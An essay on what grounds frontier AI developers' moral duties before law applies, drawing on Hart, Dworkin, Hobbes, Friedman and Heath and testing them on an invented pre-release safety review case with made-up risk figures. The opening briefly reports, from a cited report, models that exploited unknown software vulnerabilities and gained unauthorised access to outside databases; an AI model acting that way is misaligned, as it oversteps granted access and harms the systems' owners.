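# What Grounds the Moral Duties of Frontier AI Developers Before Any Law Governs Them

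## What it means for a developer to have a duty before there is a law

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models write software, work on scientific problems and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some of the abilities that make them useful also make them dangerous. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites models that have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Lawmakers also worry about larger harms. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident.

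Most of the people hurt by such an incident would have no dealings with the company, and statutes cover only part of what could go wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether a company that puts strangers at risk owes them anything that no law yet requires, and about where such a duty would come from. Some hold that a company need only obey the law, while others derive further duties from people's rights, from the rules a good government would make, or from the company's own promises.

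### Moral duty, legal duty and ground

A moral duty is something an agent is wrong not to do, whether or not any law requires it. A legal duty is a requirement that a legal system recognises through statutes, regulations or court decisions. The two often overlap, but either can exist without the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority*, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart held that a duty is legally valid if it passes the legal system's own tests for what counts as law, and morally valid only if there are sound moral reasons to comply with it. A bad statute can therefore create a legal duty that nobody has any moral reason to obey. This section concerns the opposite case, a moral duty that no law requires.

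The ground of a duty is the fact that makes it binding, which is easy to confuse with the evidence for the duty or the pressure to honour it. The ground of a factory's duty to keep poison out of a river, for example, is presumably that people downstream drink the water. A toxicologist's report is evidence for the duty, and the prospect of a lawsuit is pressure to honour it. The ground would remain even if a lawsuit became impossible, because people would still drink the water.

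Writing about AI companies often mixes moral duties with reasons of self-interest. Frye's *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that companies keep their responsibility when federal regulation recedes. Much of its case rests on litigation, reputation and the bottom line, which are reasons for a prudent company to behave well. They would not apply to a company that was sure it would never face a court or an angry customer. Frye also argues that companies can foresee well-documented kinds of harm. That reason is closer to a ground for moral duty, and it would still apply to such a company.

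### Whether a duty exists, and who can enforce it

Whether a frontier developer has duties beyond the law, what grounds those duties, and who will make it comply are separate questions. People who doubt that such duties exist often ask the last one, which is a fair question.

The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin held that having a legal duty means being subject to a sovereign's command, with some risk of punishment for disobeying. If every duty worked like that, a duty without an enforcer would be a contradiction. Hart's criticisms discredited the theory, and two of them also apply to moral duties. The highest courts have a duty to apply the law even though nobody will punish them for failing to. And "you have a duty not to murder" cannot mean only "if you murder, you will go to prison", because the law forbids murder even to someone willing to serve the sentence. Penalties normally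 reinforce a duty that already exists.

Hart's early account based obligation on social practice, where Austin had based it on punishment. According to Hart, people have an obligation only when they practise a social rule that they back with serious pressure and believe to be important. A developer whose rivals all skip some precaution would then have no obligation to take it, because there would be no such practice. But critics noted that a lone vegetarian in a meat-eating society can intelligibly speak of an obligation not to eat meat. The vegetarian may be wrong about meat, and the example shows only that the absence of a practice does not settle whether an obligation exists. People can also press others to do things they have no obligation to do, as when they regularly urge mugging victims to hand over their wallets. Hart later modified his account.

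The idea that companies can have responsibilities before any law imposes them is also familiar outside philosophy. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) apply to every business of any size in any country. The commentary in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 11* describes a responsibility to respect human rights that exists whether or not states are able or willing to meet their own obligations, and "over and above compliance with national laws". But the United Nations text also states that it creates no new obligations in international law, so governments on the Human Rights Council endorsed the responsibility while declining to give it legal force. Their endorsement does not explain why companies have this responsibility. The commentary calls it a "global standard of expected conduct", but others' expectations of a company are at most evidence of what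 it owes.

### Three senses of "before any law"

In the plainest sense, a developer acts before any law when no legal rule covers what it is doing. This is rarer than it sounds, because general law usually applies to new activities. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, argues that negligence law already applies, and that courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not just by what companies commonly do.

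A rule can also exist without settling what a developer must do. "Take reasonable care" is a rule, but it doesn't specify whether to pay for outside testing. Statutes may be just as open-ended. SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The developer must also disclose, for each new model, the extent to which outside evaluators took part. As written, a developer could disclose that none did. The legislators seem to have seen the gap, since one of their findings is that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but that finding is in the preamble and imposes no obligation.

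The last possibility is that only some countries have a rule. A company can train a model in one country and harm people in another, so the rule may not protect the people at risk. According to the 2011 United Nations commentary, international human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad.

In December 2026, frontier developers mostly face rules that leave the important choices open or apply only in some places. California's act is in force and those of New York and Illinois begin to take effect in January 2027, but federal safeguards are voluntary and the bills in Congress have not become law (Tam 2026, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

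### How a rule that nobody has enacted could bind anyone

Many accounts of duty without law rely on an ideal rule, one that nobody has enacted but that a well-working authority would adopt, or that people would have most reason to accept. Suppose that a competent and honest regulator would require every frontier developer to undergo an outside safety review before releasing a model. If no such regulator exists, why should a developer care today what it would require?

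One answer is that the ideal rule is decent evidence of a duty that already exists. The size of the danger, the cost of the review and the people in harm's way would ground the duty, and a good regulator would base its rule on those facts. Somebody who drives very fast past a school does wrong even if the town has never put up a sign, and the limit a sensible town would have set is a good indication of how wrong.

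A second, more deflating answer is that the ideal rule describes only what the law should be, so it gives legislators a reason to act but gives the company no new duty. This is plainly correct for some rules. Even if a sensible authority would have everyone drive on the left, no driver has a reason to start doing so alone in a country where people drive on the right. Much of the dispute about AI developers is over whether a safety review is more like changing sides of the road or more like slowing down near a school, which a driver has reason to do even if no one else does.

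The most ambitious answer is that the ideal rule constitutes the duty. Skipping the review would then be wrong because a good authority would forbid it, or because people would have agreed to forbid it. The second reason relies on hypothetical agreement, meaning what people would accept, or could not reasonably reject, under stated conditions, though nobody has asked them.

The classic objection to basing duties on hypothetical agreement was a response to John Rawls. Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own talents, tastes or convictions, and argued that they would settle on two particular principles of justice. Dworkin (1973), in *The Original Position*, granted for the sake of argument that they would, and asked why that should matter to people who never made the choice. An actual contract is itself a reason to hold someone to a bad bargain,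 because they agreed to it. A hypothetical contract, Dworkin wrote, is "no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he did not know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday merely because he would have accepted that price on Monday.

The painting example has a parallel among AI companies. Several developers might all have agreed to outside reviews before they knew which of them would pull ahead, but the one that did pull ahead never signed an agreement.

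As an exception, Dworkin allowed that a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may ask whether the man would consent to a transfusion, because the answer shows what he was inclined to want at that moment. This reasoning does not justify applying a rule to someone who now rejects it.

In Dworkin's other example, two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One proposes throwing the hand in, but the other is about to win and refuses. The second player might have accepted the proposal before the game, but saying so is a way of insisting that the proposal is so fair and sensible that only a player with money at stake in this hand would object. Saying "you would have agreed" is therefore an argument about fairness, and the imagined agreement adds nothing of substance to it.

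Defenders of contract theories usually more or less accept this. They reply that the imagined agreement was never supposed to bind by itself, but to show reasons that already hold. Dworkin quotes Rawls as saying nearly this, that the conditions of the imagined choice are ones people do accept, or could be persuaded by reflection to accept. But if the underlying reasons create the duty, the agreement is only evidence of it, and the duty's ground is whatever made agreement reasonable.

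Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, thinks that a contract theory of morality can survive Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical agreement does not bind as a signature does. Stark calls this objection the "standard indictment" and argues that it draws its force from a comparison with actual consent. The comparison suits political principles, which a state enforces against its citizens. But most moral duties never rested on actual consent, and few people think that the duty not to injure others holds only for those who have agreed to it. A theory of moral duty is therefore not defective because the agreement it describes is hypothetical. This seems right as far as it goes. It removes one objection to the claim that imagined agreement constitutes a duty, but it leaves open whether a fact about what people would accept can make an act wrong.

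Dworkin's objection is a serious obstacle for a government that wants to fine a frontier developer for breaking a rule nobody passed. It gives the developer much less moral justification for skipping the review, because the reasons that would have led it to agree may still apply.

### Whether a company can have duties at all

A company is a legal person, so it can have legal duties. Whether it can have moral duties is less obvious, because it has no conscience apart from those of the people who work there, and "the developer ought to do this" might be shorthand for a claim about its directors and staff. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that the prevailing view among philosophers is that institutions are moral agents and can have moral duties. The paper adopts a weak version of this view, on which an institution's moral agency ultimately reduces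 to that of its individual members.

Whether a company itself can have duties, or only individuals can, matters less than one might expect. If only individuals have duties, a developer's duty to get a safety review becomes a duty of the people who can order one, chiefly the executives and the board. Porter and colleagues also propose that people should be able to fulfill, in practice, any responsibility attached to their role. An engineer cannot halt a release for six months and so has no duty to, but may well have a duty to raise the alarm. Assigning duties only to individuals works badly when many people each shaped a decision a little and no one person made it, which Porter and colleagues, like others, call the problem of many hands. A duty of the company itself also remains when its executives leave. From here on, "the developer's duty" can mean a duty of the company or of the individuals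 in it.

### The review case

This report uses an invented example to test each account of duty. The example's figures are made up and are not estimates of any real model's risk.

In a hypothetical industry of five frontier AI developers, one has a finished model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would kill 8 million of the world's 8 billion people. An outside safety review and the resulting repairs would take six months and cut the chance to 1 in 10,000. No law requires the review, and the four rivals will not do one.

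| Invented figures | Release now | Release after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 8 million | 8 million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 800 |
| Risk of death for each person | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |

Expected deaths are the chance of the disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 8 million deaths gives 8,000. The disaster would kill one person in every thousand, so someone who does not know whether they would be among the victims faces a risk of a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The review prevents 7,200 expected deaths and takes half a year.

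If the developer releases the model without a review, nothing terrible happens in 999 cases out of 1,000, and 8 million people die in the remaining case. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, although no possible outcome has that number. Theories of duty differ sharply over whether to consider each person's tiny risk before the release or the victims' total loss afterwards.

The example is simpler than a real case, because nobody can measure a real model's danger so exactly or know in advance what a review would achieve. The absence of a law is realistic enough. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from January 2028, but according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditors will judge compliance with the act and the company's internal controls, which is different from reviewing a model before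 its release.

No statute requires the review, and the other four companies are not doing reviews. So if the developer does wrong by releasing the model now, the reason must be something other than breaking a statute or departing from industry custom.

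## The view that a company owes only what the law requires

On the simplest view of the review case, the developer does nothing wrong by releasing its model now, and anyone who objects should take the matter to the legislature. This view still places limits on AI companies, because general law against fraud, homicide and carelessness applies to them as it does to everyone else. Its supporters deny only that companies have beyond-compliance duties, meaning moral duties that go further than the law in force.

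### Hobbes on justice without a sovereign

The oldest argument for the view comes from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes imagined people living without a government strong enough to restrain them. Each has reason to fear the others and to strike first, so they live in a state of war in which nothing can be unjust, since "where no law, no injustice". In the chapter *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, Hobbes defines injustice as breaking a covenant, a binding agreement to do something later. A covenant is not valid while either side has good reason to fear that the other will not keep it, and only a power able to punish them both can remove that fear. Without a government, therefore, there are no valid covenants to break.

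A frontier developer could use this argument. Its rivals have made no enforceable promise to take precautions, and no single authority governs developers in every country. Hobbes thought that sovereigns themselves face one another like gladiators with their weapons pointed.

But Hobbes also held that people can work out laws of nature by reason, and that these laws always bind the conscience. They do not always require people to act on them, because someone who keeps promises when nobody else does becomes "a prey to others". Hobbes made that exception for people trying to stay alive, and it doesn't obviously cover a company that would lose six months of sales.

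Developers live under a state, not in a state of nature, and Hobbes held that inside a state the laws of nature become part of the civil law and bind people even if nobody publishes them. The same later chapters, reproduced by Renascence Editions, contain the line that best supports the law-only view, that a subject's remaining liberties "depend on the silence of the law". His examples of these liberties are buying and selling, and choosing a home, a diet and a trade. Exposing the rest of the population to a risk of death is unlike these, and it is hard to reconcile with his summary of the unwritten law, that nobody should do to others what they would think unreasonable if done to themselves. Hobbes gave the sovereign's judges the final say on what that law means, so the duty it creates is limited, but it applies even without a statute.

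### Friedman on other people's money

Modern defenders mostly start from the manager's job. The economist Milton Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argued that only people have responsibilities, and that a corporate executive is an employee of the company's owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the basic rules of society. An executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's interest requires is therefore spending the owners' money on a cause they did not choose. In effect, the executive levies a tax and decides how to spend it, which is a government's job, without having been elected to do so.

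If the six-month review would cost the developer's owners $3 billion in lost profit, then on Friedman's account an executive who orders it taxes them $3 billion for the benefit of strangers. Friedman also anticipated the reply that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He wrote that people who say so have failed to persuade a majority and are "seeking to attain by undemocratic procedures what they cannot attain by democratic procedures".

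The comparison with taxation works well for charity but badly when the company itself creates the danger. A one-in-a-million risk of death for 8 billion people is a very large externality, meaning a cost that falls on people who are not party to an activity and that its price does not reflect. In the review case, if anyone is levying a tax without representation, it is the developer that releases the model. Friedman defended markets on the ground that all parties to a voluntary exchange benefit or need not take part, but people at risk from a model cannot decline to take part. He looked to government to solve such problems and did not say what a company should do before the government acts.

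An agent also may not do for someone what that person may not do themselves. If the owners of a building may not let its balconies fall on passers-by, appointing a manager does not make it permissible. So even a manager whose duties are all owed to the owners has to ask what the owners may do to strangers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* lists arguments besides Friedman's for putting owners first, including that managers have made owners a promise and that owners are especially vulnerable because they bear the residual risk. These arguments support a duty to owners, but they don't show that managers have no other duties. The entry also notes that defenders of owners' priority stress how easily everyone else can leave a company, which is often true of customers and staff but not of a dangerous model's potential victims.

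### Whether a legislature's silence is a decision

Friedman's remark about undemocratic procedures contains an argument that does not depend on what a company owes its owners. On this argument, a legislature that declines to regulate has chosen on the public's behalf, and a company that then imposes its own limits puts its judgement in place of the public's.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made this argument in February 2026 during a dispute with Anthropic. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) reports that Michael refused to let one company set policies "above and beyond what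 Congress has passed", because existing surveillance laws had already been through the democratic process. The technology writer John Gruber (2026) raised the same worry, asking whether elected leaders or the chief executives of contractors should set defence policy. Gruber also noted that Congress was absent from the dispute, which is a difficulty for an argument that relies on what Congress has decided.

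Congress appears to have delayed deciding on the safety of frontier models in 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that eleven AI bills had passed the House Science Committee but none had reached the House floor. Their lead author, Representative Jay Obernolte, called this "a frustratingly slow process". The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that would require developers of the largest models to submit to review by independent organisations, was still waiting for a committee hearing. Some of the delay was deliberate. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that AI legislation can't be rushed. But lawmakers can take time over a rule without thinking it unnecessary. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*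 (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought it still unclear what the new Congress would do about AI.

Elected officials have also worked to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. Congress had made little progress of its own by then, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Two months later the White House declared itself "categorically opposed" to a Republican-sponsored Utah bill on transparency and child safety, according to Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*. A defender of the law-only view may fairly cite these as political choices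 by an elected president. But they concerned which government should make the rules, and are little help to a developer judging whether its model is safe to release.

The federal executive favours review, so a company that volunteers for one is hardly overruling the government. An order of June 2026 asked developers to submit frontier models to the government voluntarily, up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In September the heads of several AI companies signed an accord with Trump that includes internal and external safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

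Even a deliberate decision not to legislate settles only what the state will punish. Legislators may leave something alone because a rule would quickly become outdated, or because they expect companies to behave well without one. Hobbes, who gave sovereigns almost unlimited authority, allowed only that silence is "sometimes" a sign of consent, and noted that many unjust actions go unchecked for longer than anyone can remember. The argument that a company owes only what the law requires is much stronger if a legislature has studied outside reviews and voted them down because the delay would cause more deaths than the reviews prevented. A developer should take that decision seriously as evidence about the value of the reviews.

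### What is not forbidden is permitted

Another argument for the law-only view is that people are freer when they can find out in advance what they may do. A company that has to guess at unwritten duties can't plan a release or tell investors what it will cost, and two honest companies may guess differently.

Hobbes gives this argument some support, since he held that a law binds only those who have some means of knowing it. He exempted the laws of nature because people can work those out for themselves, and the argument should have the same limit. Nobody can discover by reflection that a review should take 60 days instead of 90, so a company does no wrong by missing a deadline that no one has set. But a developer that knows of a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 8 million people can see a reason to check first without a published rule.

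"Permitted" is also ambiguous. If the law does not forbid something, the state may not punish people for it, and that is the protection planning needs. It does not follow that nobody may criticise them. It is legal to abandon a sick friend, and knowing that this is wrong does not stop people from planning their lives. Companies already plan around legal standards as open-ended as reasonable care.

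Howell (2024) made a narrower argument from liberty in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, written for the American Enterprise Institute before California passed SB 53. Howell argued that if a carmaker were liable whenever someone used its car to carry a bomb, it would sell cars only to people it could control. That is a good reason not to blame developers for everything others do with their models. But Howell assumed that the carmaker must take due care to make the car safe for its intended purpose.

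### "No duty" and "no new law"

Opponents of AI regulation often sound as if they hold the law-only view when they hold a different one. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and leading critic of proposed AI laws, is a clear example. "First and foremost, it is on them to make their products safe," he said of the developers in a September 2026 interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. "If you can't control it, then don't do it." When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for an industry slowdown, Sacks told them in a post to go ahead without asking anyone's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post.

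Sacks thus accepts that the companies have a duty but denies that it needs a new law. He appealed mostly to their self-interest, saying that they face huge product liability and that customers dislike unpredictable models. These reasons give companies an incentive to honour the duty but don't explain why they have it. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe has also chosen to rely on liability, with strict liability for standalone software from 9 December 2026.

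Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) likewise prefers liability, which grows with what a product does, to compulsory audits, which a large company can absorb more easily than a start-up. Its disagreement with supporters of audits is about which laws to have. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, but he has also encouraged the industry to practise "self-policing", which requires companies to have some standard to enforce. Michael came closer to denying the duty when he described the system as one in which Congress and agencies write the rules "and people comply", but he was talking about limits on military customers, not a company's precautions with its own product.

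### Concealment, killing and custom

The strict view, that companies owe only legal compliance, is therefore rarer than opposition to regulation. It also has trouble with cases that statutes don't cover. Suppose the developer's tests reveal the 1 in 1,000 danger and no law requires it to tell anyone. It is hard to explain on this view why the developer shouldn't publish a reassuring safety summary that leaves the result out.

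Friedman would presumably reject the view that a company owes only what the law requires. His best-known formula allows a business to pursue profit in open competition "without deception or fraud". If deception is wrong only where a law forbids it, those words add nothing to an instruction to obey the law. If it is wrong anyway, a company has at least one duty that does not come from law.

That formula does not mention killing, and a developer could comply with it by announcing the danger honestly and releasing the model the same day. But Friedman's fuller statement of the rules of society covers "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom", and it is hard to think of a society whose customs let people endanger strangers' lives for money. So a manager who follows Friedman exactly has to consider ethical custom as well as statutes.

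A defender could answer that the relevant customs are those of AI developers, and that in the review case four out of five developers skip the review. But Friedman wrote of the rules of the society, and an industry that sets its own customs could excuse itself from almost anything. Custom is still a weak basis for duty, as the case of the lone vegetarian suggests, and it gives little guidance on new questions, such as how long a model review should take. Friedman's appeal to custom therefore allows for moral duties beyond the law without explaining what grounds them.

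A stricter version of the view drops custom and honesty and requires only obedience to law. Its defenders still have to explain why a company should obey the law. If the reason is to avoid fines, obedience is only prudent. If the reason is that laws protect people, or that it is unfair to avoid burdens which others carry, the same reason will sometimes apply where no law exists. The strict version also implies that reckless killing becomes wrong only when a statute against it takes effect. Legislators then could not ban it because it is already wrong, which is the most obvious reason to ban it.

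### What the view implies for the review case

On the strict view, the developer may release its model at once. Friedman's version with ethical custom probably requires some precaution, though it doesn't settle which. Under his version without custom, the answer depends on whether the review is profitable, and invented figures show why it might not be.

Suppose the developer is worth $1 trillion and a disaster would wipe out all of it. Owners can lose only their stake in a company, so together they can lose at most $1 trillion. The review lowers the chance of disaster by 0.0009, which is worth $900 million to the owners (0.0009 × $1 trillion). It costs them $3 billion, so a manager who thinks only of their returns will skip it. But if each death counts as a loss of just $1 million, the 7,200 expected deaths that the review prevents come to $7.2 billion, more than twice its cost. Most of that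 benefit goes to people who own no shares, and even unlimited lawsuits could not make a bankrupt company pay for all the harm.

Skipping the review is also a political decision. *On the Social Responsibilities of Business*, a reply to Friedman, points out that product safety and pollution levels already result from businesses' policy decisions. A developer that releases its model has decided, for 8 billion people, that a one-in-a-million risk of death is acceptable.

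### What survives

Friedman's worry about executives spending other people's money remains a good one, within limits. He asked how an executive would know whether holding down prices reduces inflation, and there is no good answer. But a developer knows more than almost anyone about the dangers of its own model, so it has much better standing to spend $3 billion on making that model safer than on retraining workers in other industries. Friedman classed a company's extra spending to reduce its own pollution with charity, which seems a mistake, but he was right that managers may not treat their owners' money as a fund for improving the world. Even spending on safety has to be in some proportion to the danger it removes. Owners may also choose aims other than profit, as Friedman allowed, and an executive who can't persuade them to pay for a precaution may resign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left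 Anthropic in September 2026, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

Michael and Gruber also have a point about private rule, whatever one thinks of the dispute over Claude. A company that decides which lawful things other people may do with a widely used technology is making rules for people who can't vote it out. This concern is stronger when a company's limits fall on others than when they fall on itself. A developer that delays its own model for an outside review restricts mainly itself, although its customers wait longer too. Using its lead to dictate safety rules to its four rivals would be much harder to justify.

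## Acting as an ideal regulator would require

The usual defence of profit-seeking is that it benefits everyone else too. Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, accepts that defence and has spent two decades working out what it implies for cases where it does not. He set out his theory, the market failures approach to business ethics, in his 2014 book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* and restated it in 2023. He concludes that companies have duties beyond complying with the law, using the same economics that people often use to deny such duties.

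### Why competition needs a justification

A baker may cut prices until another baker on the same street has to close. In most other settings, people would think badly of someone who took away a neighbour's living for gain. According to *Joseph Heath's Ethics for Capitalists* (Mejia and Mass, 2024), Heath compares business with war because both involve conduct people normally regard as antisocial. For both, he asks what could justify the practice at all, and then how people should behave within it.

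Heath justifies competition by its results. If two bakers both charged $6 a loaf, they would do well. But each could win the other's customers by charging $5, so the price would fall until it barely covered the cost of baking. This hurts the bakers but benefits everyone who eats bread. Heath calls the market a "staged competition". Governments keep it going on purpose, as Rauterberg points out in *The Corporation's Place in Society*, a review of Heath's 2014 book. Managers who agree on a price with their competitors can go to prison, although ordinary morality usually encourages cooperation.

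Economists make the claim exact in the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which holds that perfectly competitive markets always reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, one where no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (Endörfer and Larue 2024) lists among the conditions for perfect competition that people have complete and consistent preferences, that there is a market for everything, that trading costs nothing, that nobody has market power and that no activity puts unpriced costs on outsiders. When one of these conditions fails and the outcome is inefficient as a result, economists call it a market failure.

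On Heath's approach, then, managers may compete hard, but only with profit-making strategies that would be permissible under perfect competition. A baker who earns more by finding a cheaper way to make good bread has given people what they want with fewer resources, which is why society accepts a rival baker's loss. If the baker instead earns more by tipping ash into the river, the people downstream are left to deal with it. The case for competition doesn't justify that profit, so for Heath the baker may not pursue it, whether or not a law forbids tipping ash.

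Heath doesn't expect legislation to close all the gaps, because the law is "a somewhat blunt instrument". Legislators often lack the information to write the best rule, and enforcing it may cost more than it saves. He compares the remaining duties to sportsmanship. A cyclist who wins using a new drug that the authorities haven't yet banned has broken no rule, but few people would call the victory fair.

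Heath (2023), in *Ethics for Capitalists*, holds that the pursuit of profit must be consistent with the purpose of market institutions, which is to promote the efficient production and allocation of goods. His 2014 version was about professional managers, but the restatement, as Mejia and Mass describe it, applies to anyone who does business in a market. People may decide in their own interest how much to produce, what to charge and how to produce more cheaply. But they must show restraint when they have market power, avoid or at least minimise negative externalities, refrain from creating or exploiting gaps in the other side's knowledge, and avoid driving up the cost of making contracts, even where the law does not require it. The duty about externalities matters most for a frontier developer.

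### Using regulators' reasons before there is a regulation

Governments justify many regulations by pointing to market failures. In 2011 the philosopher Wayne Norman pointed out how odd it was that scholars who argue for duties beyond legal compliance mostly use other ideas, such as corporate citizenship or the claims of stakeholders. He complained that these ideas are vague and don't separate what a company owes from what it would be generous to do. He proposed using the regulators' reasons to justify these duties too. If the harm to people downstream justifies a law against tipping ash into a river, it is also a reason for a baker not to tip ash there before the law exists.

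Some rules are missing for good reason, however. According to Norman's entry on business ethics in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2013), a regulation might violate a basic liberty, cost more than it gains or be too difficult to monitor. The entry also lists technology that changes faster than regulators can act, legislators who lack the political will, and a lack of consensus on whether the practice is wrong.

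A company's duty depends on which of these causes explains the missing rule. If a rule's burdens would outweigh its benefits, a good regulator wouldn't adopt it, so a company has no duty to act as though it existed. If lawmakers are merely slow or unwilling, the reasons for the rule still hold, and the company still has the duty. Congress's inaction on frontier models in 2026 looks mostly like this. Other rules are missing because regulators would find them too hard to monitor. An inspector can't easily tell whether a developer has searched hard for dangerous abilities in its model, but the developer knows, so its duty can go further than even a well-drafted statute would.

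Norman also uses the approach against Friedman. If managers must raise profits within the existing law and ethical custom, they should lobby against any new law that would benefit society but cost the firm's owners money. Norman thinks this undercuts the main reason for having markets, which is that they make people better off.

Hasko von Kriegstein, another philosopher, sums up the approach as requiring managers to behave as if they were complying with an ideal regulatory regime. But he rejects the professional reason its proponents gave for this duty. They held that the competitive market defines the manager's role, so a manager who undermines the market betrays that role, as a doctor would by harming patients. Von Kriegstein objects that the firm defines the manager's role. Heath himself, following the economist Ronald Coase, explains firms as a way to avoid costly market transactions,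 because people inside a firm follow instructions instead of bargaining over every task. A purely professional duty would then be owed to the firm, which may profit from the market failure.

Von Kriegstein starts instead with the shareholders. They are the ones who seek profit in the market, so the limits on seeking it apply to them first, and managers inherit those limits as their agents. Otherwise owners could escape a duty by hiring a manager. This seems a better basis for the duty. It also implies that if a frontier developer is wrong to release a model without a review, investors who press for the early release share in the wrong.

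### The ideal rule for the review case

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply the market failures approach to AI companies, but it applies fairly directly. The risk of disaster is an externality, so Heath's duty to minimise externalities covers it. Bargaining sometimes solves such problems, as when a factory pays its neighbours to put up with smoke, but a developer can't bargain with 8 billion people over one release. Lawsuits wouldn't solve the problem either, because the developer would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm.

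An ideal regulator would compare the deaths the review prevents with the cost of the delay. The review prevents 7,200 expected deaths. If preventing each death is worth $10 million, a figure invented for illustration, preventing them all is worth $72 billion. The regulator would then require the review if the six-month delay cost society less than that.

The cost to society differs from the $3 billion in profit that the owners lose. Some of that profit may go to rival developers, and a regulator doesn't count transfers between companies as a loss to society. But customers go without a better model for six months. That loss could be large, and it could include lives if the model would have sped up medical research. If the delay itself led to 7,200 deaths, the review would have no net benefit. Without deaths on that scale, $72 billion is a lot for a delay to cost. It comes to $9 for every person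 in the world, most of whom would hardly notice the wait.

The regulator might prefer to charge developers for the harm they can expect to cause instead of ordering reviews. The developer would still choose the review with the invented figures.

| Invented figures | Release now | Release after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 800 |
| Charge at $10 million per expected death | $80 billion | $8 billion |
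| Profit lost through delay | none | $3 billion |
| Cost to the developer | $80 billion | $11 billion |

Nobody levies this charge, so an early release costs the developer almost nothing unless the disaster happens. A developer that acts as if it were under an ideal regime makes the choice it would make if it had to pay the charge.

The same arithmetic limits the duty. Suppose a second six-month review would cut the remaining risk by another nine-tenths. It would prevent 720 expected deaths, a benefit worth $7.2 billion. If the extra delay cost society $10 billion, an ideal regulator would not require the review. This partly answers Friedman's worry about spending other people's money, because a developer that follows the standard pays only to reduce harm from its own product, and stops when further precautions would cost more than the harm they prevent.

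The result depends heavily on the size of the risk. If each life is valued at $10 million, the disaster would be an $80 trillion loss, so a review that costs society $3 billion is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about 1 in 27,000. Developers and their critics could easily disagree about whether a review would lower it that much, and without a regulator nobody has the authority to settle the question.

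### Steinberg's objection from an imperfect world

Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, argues that the approach gives no practical guidance. Heath asks managers to avoid strategies that would reduce efficiency under perfect competition. Steinberg replies that perfect competition doesn't exist, and that satisfying as many of its conditions as possible does not produce the most efficient result in an imperfect market. He concludes that we cannot derive any substantive ethical guidelines from what would be efficient in a perfect market.

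The middle step relies on the theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. Suppose one company makes all of a country's cement and pollutes the air in the process. Because it has no competitors, it charges more and sells less cement than competing firms would, so it also pollutes less. Breaking up the monopoly would restore one condition of perfect competition, but the extra pollution could leave people worse off overall.

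This is a good objection to Heath's version of the duty, that companies should behave as though markets were perfectly competitive, because acting on a false assumption can easily backfire. Von Kriegstein's wording is safer because an ideal regulator would know that the economy is full of monopolies and unpriced pollution, and would ask what a rule would do in that economy.

Steinberg's argument may also count against regulation, because legislators work in the same imperfect economy as companies. If a market failure can't give a cement company any reason to pollute less, it is hard to see how it could justify a clean-air law. Regulators cope with the imperfections by estimating the effects of each particular rule, and a company can do the same for its own product.

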